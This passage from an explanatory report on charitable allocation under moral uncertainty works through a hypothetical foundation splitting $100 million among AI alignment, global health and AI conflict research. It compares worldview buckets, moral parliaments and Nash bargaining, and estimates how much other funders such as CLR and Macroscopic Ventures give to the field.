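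Open Philanthropy illustrates the principle by extending its hypothetical choice between hens and people, in which $1 million spent on hens does as much good on average as improving 5 million years of human life. The funder then finds a rare-disease treatment that would improve 2 million years of human life for $1 million. The treatment is 1,000 times as good as ordinary grants for people, but spending on hens still does more good on average. Open Philanthropy thinks there is a strong intuitive case for funding the treatment anyway.

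Suppose the trustees have merged their long-term views and are considering whether the principle justifies moving $10 million from alignment to conflict research. The table shows how the entire $100 million scores on each view before and after the move.

| Division of the $100 million | Upside-focused view | Present-generation view | Suffering-focused view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged long-term bucket ($60 million alignment, $40 million global health) | 6,040 | 5,200 | 640 |
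| Separate buckets ($50 million alignment, $40 million global health, $10 million conflict research) | 5,340 | 5,050 | 1,540 |
| Best possible division by that view's standards | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,900 |

The move lowers the score by 12% on the upside-focused view and by 3% on the present-generation view, and more than doubles it on the suffering-focused view. That looks like the kind of trade the principle recommends, but there are two reasons for doubt. On the suffering-focused view, conflict research is ten times as good as the next option, whereas the rare-disease treatment was a thousand times as good as its competitors. Also, a view with 10% credence may not count as highly plausible.

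The case is better for a smaller grant. Open Philanthropy suggested that the first money a funder spends under any worldview might often be an outlier, because it pays for someone to learn the field, find the best projects and advise other donors. Moving only $1 million to conflict research would lower the upside-focused score by about 1% and raise the suffering-focused score by 14%. The gain might be larger, since the trustees' assumption of constant returns up to $10 million probably understates how good the first projects are. The principle gives reasonable support to a first grant of $1 million or $2 million, and much weaker support to the full $10 million. Open Philanthropy found it unclear how to apply the principle, and thought any particular case would be highly debatable.

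### Different prices for the same thing

Sempere (2023) objects in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that fixed buckets make a funder value the same things inconsistently. Suppose the invented foundation gives each bucket a fixed sum in each of two years. In the first year, the last $1 million in global health saves 250 lives, and the last $1 million in conflict research pays for five years of a researcher's time. By the second year, the foundation has run out of the best malaria projects, so the last $1 million in global health saves 150 lives. A training course has also produced some cheaper junior researchers, so the last $1 million in conflict research pays for eight years of work.

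In effect, the foundation gave up saving 50 lives for each year of research in the first year and about 19 in the second. It would have done better to move $1 million from conflict research to global health in the first year and the same amount back in the second. If the extra money had worked as well as the last $1 million in each bucket, this would have saved 100 more lives and paid for three more years of research. The fixed split is therefore worse by the standards of both worldviews.

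The replies under *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* include a good answer to this example. A funder with only one worldview would have the same problem if it spent a fixed sum every year, so the mistake is fixing the annual sums. The trustees could let each bucket spend early or save for later. If they brought $1 million of the global health money forward and delayed $1 million of the conflict research money, they would gain the same 100 lives and three years of research without any trade between views. The flexible half of Open Philanthropy's straightforward charity money works this way.

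Lending between buckets could save even more, but it is riskier. One commenter imagines that supporters of work on AI risk grow more alarmed every year and keep borrowing from the animal welfare bucket, promising to repay the money when they calm down. The separate bucket was meant to protect animal welfare in case the alarm was mistaken. Borrowers would need to tell lenders in advance what evidence would make them less alarmed. Another commenter notes that charities can't build up staff if a cause receives $100 million one year and $20 million the next. Sempere agrees that stability matters and suggests rebalancing every few years.

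Sempere argues more broadly that the relative value of two causes should not depend on how much money is in each bucket. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from one funder, and he would be surprised if that person, acting on their considered preferences, passed up such gains. His critics answer that one person can find several moral views plausible without having a settled exchange rate between them, and that a sensible way of combining several sets of preferences need not look like maximising a single one.

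Sempere would rather invest in estimating the relative value of grants across causes, which he thinks would cost Open Philanthropy less than $10 million. He admits that such estimates are advanced only in global health and related fields, and are very rudimentary for speculative long-term causes, of which conflict research is among the most speculative. Better estimates could still help the trustees decide how likely the research is to work, but wouldn't give them a moral exchange rate if they lack one.

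Defining buckets by cause creates a different inconsistency. Sempere imagines that only one koala survives in the world. A funder with an animal bucket would spend all of it on the koala, however little the money achieved. A commenter replies that this is a reason to define buckets by worldview, since someone who cares about animals and people would then turn to helping people. The trustees should define theirs by worldview too. With a bucket for AI conflict research, they would have to spend $10 million there even if the field ran out of good projects, whereas they could move money in a suffering-focused bucket to alignment once conflict projects scored below 10.

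### Doing less well by every standard

Coefficient Giving acknowledges that its approach won't maximise impact by any single standard, and considers this acceptable when acting under deep moral uncertainty. The loss is large in the trustees' example, where separate buckets achieve only 53% of the highest possible score on the upside-focused view and 51% on the present-generation view (see the table of total scores). The suffering-focused view reaches 81% because its top-ranked cause is cheap to fund and its second-ranked cause is the upside-focused view's top-ranked one.

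An upside-focused trustee might ask why her view, which has five times the credence, should give up so much more. It does so partly because alignment and global health can absorb unlimited money in this example, so every dollar that goes elsewhere is a full loss. If returns diminished as steeply as Karnofsky guessed, half the money would do far more than half the good and the losses would be smaller.

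These losses also don't show that the trustees have made a mistake. No other division of the $100 million among the three causes would score higher on one view without scoring lower on another. Moving money to alignment lowers the score on the suffering-focused or present-generation view, and moving it to global health lowers the score on the upside-focused view. The trustees could reject the division because they cared more about the loss on one view, but they would then have to compare units across views, which they were trying to avoid.

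### Grants that work against each other

Giving each worldview its own bucket works best when grants from one bucket do not affect the others. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, call the underlying idea Proportionality, which holds that someone with 10% credence in a moral theory should use 10% of her resources as that theory recommends. They find this intuitively attractive for charitable giving, but argue that it fails as a general rule.

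Splitting the budget doesn't help with decisions that can't be divided. Suppose the trustees have paid for a study of binding threats and have to decide whether to publish it. They can't split that decision among worldviews, so they need another rule.

Grants from different buckets may also cancel out. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe Jane, who is torn equally between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating people is bad. If she gives half her money to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme, the population stays the same. Preventing malaria would have done some good on both theories. A foundation could make the same mistake by using one bucket to speed up the settlement of space and another to slow it down. Conflict research and alignment are mostly compatible, though they would partly cancel if one drew researchers away from the other.

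Even when the buckets' grants are compatible, a better project can go unfunded. Suppose someone proposes a $2 million project on training methods that would make AI systems both easier to control and less inclined to fight. Each $1 million would score 90 on the upside-focused view, 20 on the present-generation view and 90 on the suffering-focused view. The trustees would not fund it from the upside-focused bucket, because alignment scores 100 there, or from the suffering-focused bucket, because conflict research scores 100 there.

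| Use of $1 million from each of the two buckets | Upside-focused view | Present-generation view | Suffering-focused view |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million for alignment and $1 million for conflict research | 130 | 25 | 110 |
| $2 million for the joint project | 180 | 40 | 180 |

The joint project is better on all three views. Kaczmarek and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to Proportionality itself, which ignores how different theories' recommendations combine. Better estimates wouldn't help, because every score in the table is already correct. The trustees will fund the project only if they let the people responsible for the two buckets agree to pay for it together.

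## Letting the worldviews vote or bargain

The joint project in the last example needs a deal between two buckets, and a moral parliament is one way to work out what deals the trustees' moral views would make. Bostrom (2009) described the idea in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, a blog post about joint work with Ord. He imagined that each moral theory sends delegates to a parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for support and then vote, and the morally uncertain person does whatever the parliament decides.

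Bargaining gives worldviews with low credence some influence. Bostrom imagines someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. Her parliament would mostly serve her own interests, but the utilitarian delegates could trade their influence on most issues for more influence on the few they care about most. She might live selfishly and still donate part of her income to research on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its whole future.

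Newberry and Ord developed the idea in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). They describe it as a family of methods, since real parliaments use many voting rules and nobody agrees on which is best. Conflict research can get anything from nothing to its full $10 million, depending on the rule.

### Ten delegates out of a hundred

In a parliament of 100 delegates, the trustees' credences give 50 seats to the upside-focused view, 40 to the present-generation view and 10 to the suffering-focused view. Suppose each delegate votes for one way of dividing the $100 million, and the division with the most votes wins. If nobody makes deals, the upside-focused delegates win, and all the money goes to alignment and none to conflict research. A series of majority votes between pairs of proposals gives the same result if ties go to the largest group, because the upside-focused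 delegates hold half the seats and a rival proposal can at best tie with theirs.

Ranked-choice voting gives the same result. Delegates rank the three causes, and the cause with the fewest first-place votes drops out. Conflict research has only 10, so it is eliminated and its votes pass to alignment, the suffering-focused delegates' second choice. Alignment then wins by 60 to 40.

Approval voting is more favorable to conflict research. Each delegate approves as many proposals as she likes, and the proposal with the most approvals wins. In the version that Rethink Priorities uses, delegates approve any division that achieves at least 80% of the best possible score on their view. No division meets this standard for both the upside-focused and the present-generation delegates. But the upside-focused and suffering-focused delegates all approve of giving $10 million to conflict research and $90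 million to alignment, which achieves 93% of the best possible score on the upside-focused view and 100% on the suffering-focused view. Every division that wins all 60 of these votes gives conflict research at least $5.8 million, though the trustees would need a tie-breaker to choose among them. If delegates lowered their standard to 50%, all 100 would approve of the split into credence-sized buckets.

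Majority voting also becomes unstable when no group holds half the seats. Suppose one seat passes from the upside-focused view to the suffering-focused view, so that the seats are split 49, 40 and 11. The table shows how three proposals score on each view.

| Proposal | Upside-focused view | Present-generation view | Suffering-focused view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $90 million for alignment, $10 million for conflict research | 9,300 | 1,850 | 1,900 |
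| B: $94 million for alignment, $6 million for global health | 9,406 | 2,480 | 946 |
| C: $90 million for global health, $10 million for conflict research | 390 | 9,050 | 1,090 |

B beats A by 89 votes to 11, C beats B by 51 to 49, and A beats C by 60 to 40. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide the result. Newberry and Ord consider such circles a major theoretical defect of moral parliaments. They also think the defect is almost unavoidable for a method that avoids fanaticism, because work by Beckstead on ordinary uncertainty suggests that any method must be reckless, too timid or prone to such circles.

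### Voting by lottery

Newberry and Ord tentatively prefer proportional chances voting. Delegates negotiate and then cast one vote each, and every option has a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Even a large majority then has a reason to bargain with a small minority, because each vote it wins over makes a bad result less likely. To avoid the risk of a fringe option winning, Newberry and Ord, like Bostrom, have the imaginary delegates believe that a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes always wins.

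If the trustees' delegates make no deals, they expect a 50% chance that all the money goes to alignment, a 40% chance that it all goes to global health, and a 10% chance of the suffering-focused ideal of $10 million for conflict research and $90 million for alignment. The suffering-focused delegates can do better by offering their ten votes to one of the larger groups if its proposal includes $10 million for conflict research. The table shows each view's expected score from the lottery.

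| Deal | Upside-focused view | Present-generation view | Suffering-focused view |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 5,970 | 5,185 | 730 |
| Present-generation and suffering-focused delegates back $90 million for global health and $10 million for conflict research | 5,195 | 5,525 | 1,045 |
| Upside-focused and suffering-focused delegates back $90 million for alignment and $10 million for conflict research | 5,620 | 5,110 | 1,180 |

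The present-generation delegates gain from the first deal, so they have a reason to propose it. The upside-focused delegates lose from it, so they do better to outbid it with the second. If the bidding ends there, the second proposal wins with 60 votes and conflict research gets its full $10 million. However, both larger groups would prefer no deals to this result, so they might agree not to bargain with the ten delegates. The idea of a parliament doesn't settle which agreements the delegates can enforce.

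### Why trade favours cheap causes

In a moral trade, people with different values each give something up and all end up with a result they consider better. Rethink Priorities describes an example from Ord's 2015 paper on the subject. One person plans to give to a gun rights group and another to a gun control group. Their donations would cancel out, so both do better by giving to Oxfam, even if neither thinks it is the best charity. Separate donors can make trades like this, and a foundation can make them among its own views.

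A field that needs little money and matters a great deal to one small group is likely to gain from such trades. Moving $10 million from an all-alignment budget to conflict research lowers the upside-focused score by 7% and raises the suffering-focused score by 90%. The ten suffering-focused delegates would give up a lot for that, and the others would need little in return. If the foundation also had to decide where to run its malaria programme and whether to fund biosecurity, those ten delegates could offer their votes on both decisions. A cause that needed $60 million would be much harder to trade for.

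A worldview still needs something to offer in a trade. Once the suffering-focused view has spent its whole $10 million bucket on conflict research, it has no money left to exchange and little reason to want any left over.

Two views can also compromise by dropping their favourites and jointly funding something both like. Suppose each view controls $1 million, its favourite cause scores 100, and it sees no value in the other's favourite. Spending separately gives each view 100 points. Putting the combined $2 million into a common second choice gives each view twice that project's score, so both gain only if it scores above 50 on both views. This is why Rethink Priorities' rule of thumb is that a compromise project must be at least half as good as each side's favourite. None of the trustees' three causes qualifies, because the second choices score 30, 20 and 10. The joint project from the previous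 section qualifies because it scores 90 on both long-term views.

Rethink Priorities thinks that wagers, like Open Philanthropy's conditional deals between buckets, might be among the most common bargains if moral views negotiated. The suffering-focused view could agree to give up money if a single AI system takes the lead, in return for extra money if several emerge together. Both sides could gain even if they agreed on the odds. But by the time anyone knew which side had won the wager, it might be too late for the research to influence early AI systems.

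### The Nash bargaining formula

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the vote with a formula from economics. The mathematician John Nash proposed the original version in 1950 as a solution to bargaining between people. Suppose there are *n* views, *uᵢ(x)* is the score of a division *x* on view *i*, *pᵢ* is the credence in that view, and *dᵢ* is its fallback point, the score it gets if bargaining fails. Among the divisions that leave no view below its fallback point, the Nash solution is the one that maximises

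*(u₁(x) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(x) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ)^pₙ*

Because the formula multiplies the gains instead of adding them, the trustees don't have to compare units between views. Multiplying every suffering-focused score by 1,000 would increase the product by the same factor for every division, without changing the winner. Splitting a view into two identical copies, each with half the weight, doesn't change the result either, because a gain raised to the power 0.05 and multiplied by itself equals the same gain raised to the power 0.1. The formula therefore avoids the counting problem that affects equal buckets and My Favourite Theory.

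Suppose that if the trustees fail to agree, the foundation spends nothing and every view scores zero. If *a*, *g* and *c* are the millions for alignment, global health and conflict research, the trustees have to maximise

*(100a + g + 30c)^0.5 × (20a + 100g + 5c)^0.4 × (10a + g + 100c)^0.1*

where the three amounts add up to 100 and *c* is at most 10. The solution is about $66.2 million for alignment, $27.0 million for global health and $6.8 million for conflict research.

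The last figure shows how the formula works. At this division, moving another $1 million from alignment to conflict research would raise the suffering-focused score by about 6.6%, lower the upside-focused score by 1.0% and lower the present-generation score by 0.4%. After weighting by the credences, the gain is 0.66 percentage points and the losses add up to the same amount, so there is no reason to move more. Conflict research gets less than $10 million partly because alignment already supplies almost half of the suffering-focused score.

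Global health gets much less than 40% of the money, even though the present-generation view has 40% credence. This is because $1 million for alignment is worth 20 points on that view, while $1 million for global health is worth only 1 point on each of the others.

### The fallback point decides most of the result

The answer changes if the fallback point is, as Rethink Priorities assumes, that each view spends its own share as it likes. For the trustees, that means starting from the credence-sized buckets, and no other division of the money can make one view better off without making another worse off.

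If each point on the upside-focused and suffering-focused views counts as 1 and each point on the present-generation view counts as 1.35, then $1 million is worth about 137 in any of the three causes. These weights have no moral meaning, but under them every way of spending the full $100 million has the same total. No reallocation can therefore make all the bargainers better off, so conflict research keeps its $10 million.

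The same calculation applies to any fallback that spends the whole budget on these three causes, so bargaining leads to whatever split the trustees chose as the fallback.

| What happens if bargaining fails | Alignment | Global health | Conflict research |
|---|---|---|---|
| The foundation spends nothing | $66.2 million | $27.0 million | $6.8 million |
| Each view gets the lowest score that any full division could give it | $53.8 million | $40.0 million | $6.2 million |
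| A lottery hands the budget to one view, with chances equal to the credences | $59 million | $40 million | $1 million |
| The likeliest view decides alone | $100 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Each view spends its own bucket | $50 million | $40 million | $10 million |
| The two long-term views share a bucket and spend it on alignment | $60 million | $40 million | Nothing |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss the second and third options and point out that no fact determines which fallback is right, because the theories aren't really negotiating. Rethink Priorities quotes them on this and agrees. Its choice of fallback is easier to defend for an organisation whose departments control their own budgets than for a single person. If the trustees have already given each view a programme officer and a budget, they know what will happen without a deal. If they haven't, choosing that fallback amounts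 to choosing buckets.

Another weakness of the second option is that its result can depend on a project nobody would fund. Adding the dangerous virus project from the earlier example makes the worst possible result far worse on the upside-focused and present-generation views. The Nash solution then changes to $90 million for alignment, $10 million for conflict research and nothing for global health. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest avoiding this by setting the fallback without any option that is worse than another on some view and better on none.

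Bargaining from buckets becomes useful when there is a project that no single bucket would fund. If the trustees add the $2 million joint project, the Nash solution funds it in full, along with about $49.4 million for alignment, $40.2 million for global health and $8.4 million for conflict research. Compared with the buckets, the score rises by about 70 points on the upside-focused view, 42 on the present-generation view and 14 on the suffering-focused view. The suffering-focused score rises even though the grant for conflict research falls by $1.6 million, because the joint project does more good by that view's standards than the lost money would have.

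### Treating each view as an owner

Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, a working paper from a 2022 fellowship at the Happier Lives Institute, treats moral theories as owners of a person's resources. If a banker plans to give away most of her earnings and has 60% credence in one theory about where the money should go, that theory would own 60% of her resources and use them as it saw fit. Theories could then trade and make contracts with each other, including contracts about the future. Lloyd also considers what should happen when the banker's credences change and when a choice can't be divided.

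On this approach, the suffering-focused view owns $10 million and can spend it on conflict research without anyone's permission. The result is the same as with buckets, except that owners may also pool their money for the joint project. Kaczmarek and colleagues, in later work with Lloyd, developed a bargaining theory meant to support splitting donations in proportion to credence. They note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, although no earlier account of moral uncertainty justified it.

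If each worldview owns a share of the money, there also has to be a rule for damage one view's grants do to another's goals. For example, conflict research might displace alignment work, and the rule would settle whether the suffering-focused view owes compensation for that, just as a legal system settles whether a factory may pollute its neighbour's river. Without such a rule, ownership favours whichever view does the harm, but a rule that demanded full compensation could make a small view's grants unaffordable.

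### Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool

Funders can try these methods with a free online tool that Rethink Priorities released in 2024. It simulates a parliament. Users choose worldviews and assign delegates to each, choose projects, and then choose an allocation method, such as My Favourite Theory, maximising expected choiceworthiness, approval voting or Nash bargaining. Another method, Moral Marketplace, gives each delegate a share of the budget to spend independently.

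The tool describes a worldview by how much it cares about five things: which species benefit, whether the beneficiaries are alive now or will exist later, whether a project creates good things or prevents bad ones, what kind of value it produces, and how much risk it involves. It comes with 19 invented projects. Each has a scale, the amount of good it would do if it succeeded and someone fully valued all its benefits. Users also enter how those benefits divide among the categories, and the chances that the project achieves nothing, succeeds spectacularly or backfires.

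To show how much the method matters, Rethink Priorities built a parliament modelled on the effective altruism community, whose members try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. In a 2019 survey, about 67% of respondents called themselves utilitarian consequentialists, and a quarter of those, or about one respondent in six, leaned towards negative utilitarianism. That is a larger share than the trustees' 10%, though the group has unusual views. The model parliament compared nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks.

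| Method | What the model parliament favoured |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Projects on global catastrophic risks |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | A mixture of cause areas, with little for standard global health projects |
| Moral Marketplace and Nash bargaining | The widest spread, with nearly the same result for both |

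The last two methods give different results only if the delegates find a deal they all prefer to spending their own shares. In the trustees' example, the buckets changed only when a joint project appeared. Rethink Priorities reports that such deals are somewhat rare in the tool.

Factual assumptions also affect the result. An invented charity that raises public awareness of existential threats did badly in a parliament that represented every worldview equally. When Rethink Priorities multiplied the charity's scale by ten, expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining favoured it, but approval voting still didn't. With a large enough scale, even a token arts project could come first on almost every worldview except negative utilitarianism. Rethink Priorities' staff spent many hours discussing the settings and found it hard to agree on them.

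### Adding conflict research to the tool

Conflict research wasn't among the nine projects, but Rethink Priorities later extended the tool so that users can add their own projects, worldviews and categories by editing a spreadsheet. Rethink Priorities' own example, *A Moral Parliament Tool for Distributing Movement Building Resources*, compares strategies for expanding the effective altruism movement, including videos and fellowships about AI safety. Rethink Priorities doesn't endorse the results, because they are sensitive to the projects' scales, for which it had no reliable data.

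The trustees would enter each project's name, its scale, the share of its benefits that goes to people alive now, and the share that comes from preventing bad things. For each worldview, the tool multiplies the scale by how much that worldview values those benefits. The figures below are invented and ignore risk. They assume that the present-generation view gives future people no weight, and that the suffering-focused view gives creating good things a tenth of the weight of preventing bad ones.

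| | Alignment | Conflict research |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of benefits for people alive now | 5% | 5% |
| Share of benefits from preventing bad things | 10% | 90% |
| Score on the upside-focused view | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Score on the present-generation view | 150 | 50 |
| Score on the suffering-focused view | 570 | 910 |

The suffering-focused score for conflict research, for example, is 1,000 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 910. Alignment scores higher than conflict research on the other two views, as it does in the trustees' table. But the gap on the suffering-focused view is much smaller than the tenfold gap the trustees use. They would have to either adjust the inputs until the tool matched their judgment or ask whether the tool's result shows that their judgment was too extreme.

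They should also check how the tool treats room for funding. By default, it assumes that returns diminish for every project, following a square-root curve. If a view's total is the sum of each cause's original score multiplied by the square root of its funding, then each view's money is divided in proportion to the squares of the scores. About $4.1 million of the upside-focused bucket would then go to conflict research. With $9.9 million from the suffering-focused bucket and $0.1 million from the present-generation bucket, the field would get about $14 million, more than the trustees think it can use. Users can change how steeply returns diminish, but they should compare any result with what the field can absorb.

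### Bluffing, threats and coin flips

The Nash formula can reward negotiators for misrepresenting what they want. Suppose the trustees use the fallback in which the foundation spends nothing, and the trustee who speaks for the suffering-focused view claims that alignment is worth nothing to her, instead of 10 points per $1 million. The formula compensates for this apparent loss by raising the grant for conflict research from $6.8 million to the full $10 million. MacAskill has replied, in a passage that Rethink Priorities quotes, that theories can't hide their preferences because they aren't agents, and that someone who misstated a theory's ranking would be deceiving only herself. This reply works for one person thinking alone, but less well for five trustees, some of whom have favourite causes, so they should agree on the scores before they choose a formula or a fallback.

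Threats are a related problem. A delegate might threaten to support something the other views consider terrible unless she gets her way, which would give her view more power than its credence justifies. Rethink Priorities asks whether a parliament should allow extortion and, if not, how to rule it out formally. A simple precaution is to fix the fallback in advance by assuming that each view spends its money on what it values most and never on harming the others.

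Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a donor who is torn between poverty and animal welfare and feels drawn to funding both. If returns are constant, the Nash formula can recommend a split, but it rates giving the whole sum to one cause, chosen by a suitably weighted coin flip, as equally good. Most people who want to split their giving would reject the coin flip, so the formula doesn't seem to capture their reason for splitting.

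The result also depends on whether the theories bargain over choices separately or together. In another of their examples, Jenny is evenly torn between two moral theories and faces two choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to prevent extinction or to help homeless people. The first theory gives much more weight to the donation, and the second gives much more weight to the killing. If the theories bargain over each choice separately, the formula has her flip a coin each time, and both theories score 0 on average. If they bargain over both choices together, she lets the two die and funds extinction prevention, and both theories score 9.

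The trustees have the same problem if they bargain over this year's $100 million and leave out next year's budget, their hiring and their rules for publishing research. Ten delegates who share a view gain most from trade when they can concede many small things in return for one large one, so a narrow agenda hurts conflict research in particular. But Newberry and Ord warn that a parliament deciding everything at once would be too complicated to give practical guidance.

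Largely because of these last two problems, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that Nash bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, though they think concerns about fanaticism could reverse that verdict. Plant, in the Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing*, tentatively reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that maximising expected choiceworthiness seems to push funders to focus fanatically on the far future, whereas bargaining would justify something like worldview diversification. For the trustees, averaging gives alignment all $100 million, while bargaining from buckets funds all three causes. But the three-way split comes from the fallback, so it supports dividing the money only for someone who already accepts that each view is entitled to a share.

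## Counting what other funders already give

The trustees' target for AI conflict research ranges from nothing to $10 million, depending on the rule they choose. The size of their grant should also depend on what other donors do. A $10 million grant may add little if others are about to fund everything useful in the field, but it may matter more than the trustees expect if those donors are about to leave.

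### What counts as conflict research

Conflict research is one part of multi-agent safety, which covers anything that can go wrong when many AI systems interact. Building software that monitors a network of shopping agents for faults, for example, is multi-agent safety work but not conflict research.

Some grants clearly fund conflict research. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI, is paying 639,830 Swedish kronor (roughly $65,000) for a project at Uppsala University on measuring AI systems' ability to coerce others. Other grants are harder to classify. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that share more than $5 million from a fund backed by AI companies and philanthropists. One, at the University of Toronto, studies how sanctions regulate groups of language models, which is close to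 the study of threats. Another, on overseeing networks of agents, is multi-agent safety research and probably not conflict research.

### The Center on Long-Term Risk's money

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) spent £2.36 million in 2024, about $3 million and slightly more than its income, according to its *Annual report and financial statements* (2024). CLR's *2025 Budget* put planned spending at only £1.5 million, or about $1.9 million. The drop partly reflects CLR giving up an office that had contributed to a 2024 bill of more than £700,000 for rent, maintenance and end-of-lease repairs. CLR budgeted slightly more for staff in 2025, £880,000 compared with the £857,000 it spent in 2024.

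The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)'s *Transparency* (2026) page, updated in October 2026, lists no budget later than 2025. CLR sought $400,000 for 2026 to expand and to keep its reserves at 12 months of spending, so that amount was only part of the year's budget.

Only some of this money pays for conflict research. In 2024, CLR devoted most of its research effort to AI conflict, but it now also does a lot of research on harmful personalities in language models. Some of that research also relates to conflict, such as its work on training that might make AI systems spiteful. If half of CLR's 2025 budget counts as conflict research, that is about $1 million.

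CLR's accounts show that grants made up £2.09 million of the £2.27 million it received in donations in 2024, but not how much each of its four named institutional donors gave.

### Macroscopic Ventures and the Cooperative AI Foundation

Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, is probably the most important donor to the field. It gave around $30 million in 2025, according to the *Macroscopic Ventures* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Its priorities are conflict, the misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and the welfare of AI systems, and there is no public breakdown of its giving among them. The *Macroscopic Ventures* profile on Impactpool, a recruitment site, gives a figure of up to $100 million a year, but this includes investments and work on animal welfare. The EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* (2023) entry, which uses Macroscopic's former name,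 put the nonprofit's assets at around $200 million in July 2022. Macroscopic was an early investor in Anthropic, so it may now be much richer.

Macroscopic committed $15 million to set up the Cooperative AI Foundation, which the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* (2025) entry describes as an endowment. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) lists a $500,000 grant to a Carnegie Mellon University laboratory on cooperative AI for 2021 to 2025. Macroscopic separately committed $3 million to the same laboratory. Granted AI's *Cooperative AI Foundation 2026 Research Grants for Multi-Agent AI Safety*, a listing on a site for grant seekers, describes a new $10 million fund from the foundation and its partners Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and ARIA, a British government research agency. The fund's priorities include giving AI agents incentives to cooperate, developing AI that helps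 people cooperate, and monitoring agent networks, so only part of the money will go to conflict research.

Adding these figures together would count some money twice. The Cooperative AI Foundation helped pay for research on spite at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), so the same dollar could appear as a commitment by Macroscopic, a grant by the foundation and income at CLR. The donors' judgments aren't fully independent either. CLR describes itself as affiliated with Macroscopic and has advised it on grants, and says this advice contributed to the growth of cooperative AI as a field.

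### A rough total

The table gives estimates of annual spending under three definitions.

| Definition | What it includes | Rough annual spending |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) only | About 2.5 full-time staff at an assumed $200,000 each | $0.5 million |
| Conflict research | Between half and all of CLR's budget, plus up to $2 million for university projects | $1 million to $4 million |
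| Multi-agent safety | Conflict research, the $10 million fund, the two AI Safety Fund projects and Macroscopic's other grants in this area | $5 million to $25 million |

The bottom of the last range assumes that the $10 million fund lasts three years. The top assumes that the whole fund is granted in one year and that a third of Macroscopic's $30 million also counts. Nobody has published figures that would narrow these ranges much. Some grants are private. Longview, which advises large donors on catastrophic risks, directed over $50 million in 2025, but sends the reports on its private funds only to the donors.

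Even the highest estimate is small compared with what the largest funder gives. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025. Its spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. The letter includes no figure for conflict research. CLR's 2025 budget from all sources was about 0.2% of Coefficient Giving's total and 1.2% of its spending on technical AI safety.

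### A target for the foundation or for the field

The trustees can apply their rule to only their own $100 million, or to all the money that they and other donors give. In the second case, they would use their own money to bring the total closer to the target.

Suppose other donors give $200 million to alignment and $100 million to global health while the foundation spends its $100 million. These figures are invented and leave out the small amount already spent on conflict research. The table shows what the foundation itself would give.

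| Rule and target | Alignment | Global health | Conflict research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buckets, own budget | $50 million | $40 million | $10 million |
| Buckets, everyone's money | $30 million | $60 million | $10 million |
| Nash bargaining, own budget | $66 million | $27 million | $7 million |
| Nash bargaining, everyone's money | $83 million | $7 million | $10 million |

Dividing the whole $400 million into buckets would give the upside-focused view $200 million, which other donors already provide. The present-generation view would get $160 million, so the foundation has to add $60 million. The suffering-focused view would get $40 million, with $10 million going to conflict research and $30 million to alignment, its second choice. For Nash bargaining, the table assumes that nobody spends anything if talks fail. The formula would then allocate about $27 million of the $400 million to conflict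 research, but the field can use only $10 million, so it gets that amount.

Counting everyone's money therefore helps a neglected field, although in this example it raises the grant only under Nash bargaining. The trustees also end up using their own credences to correct other people's giving, and other donors may respond. A donor who thinks conflict research should get no more than $5 million in total will stop giving once the foundation has given more than that.

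A simpler adjustment starts from how much more money the field could use. The trustees' $10 million is the amount it could use on top of its present income. If Macroscopic promised another $4 million, the trustees would need to give only $6 million. If current donors withdrew $5 million, the field could use $15 million, which is more than the suffering-focused bucket contains.

### When a grant displaces other money

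A grant displaces other money when it leads another donor to give less. If the foundation had paid the full $400,000 CLR asked for, Macroscopic might have spent money it had set aside for CLR on something else. The effect of the foundation's grant would then have been whatever Macroscopic funded instead.

Let *d* be the share of the grant that displaces other money. The value of $1 million is then

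*(1 − d) × score of conflict research + d × score of what the displaced money pays for*

Suppose *d* is 60% and the displaced money goes to alignment. On the suffering-focused view, the score falls from 100 to 46, still above the 10 for funding alignment directly. On the upside-focused view, it rises from 30 to 72, because much of the grant in effect pays for alignment work. If the other donors left the money in the bank, the suffering-focused score would be 40, and it would fall to 10, the same as for funding alignment directly, once *d* reached 90%. Displacement matters less if the other donor shares the suffering-focused trustee's values, since that donor's next choice is probably good by her standards too.

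The evidence on displacement in this field is mixed. At the end of 2022, CLR reported a funding shortfall and set a minimum fundraising goal of $750,000. It then planned a much smaller budget for 2023. But according to its accounts, it received £3.04 million in 2023 and ended the year with a surplus of more than £1 million. Donors filled the gap only after CLR had planned the smaller budget, so an early commitment can help even if it displaces money that would have come later.

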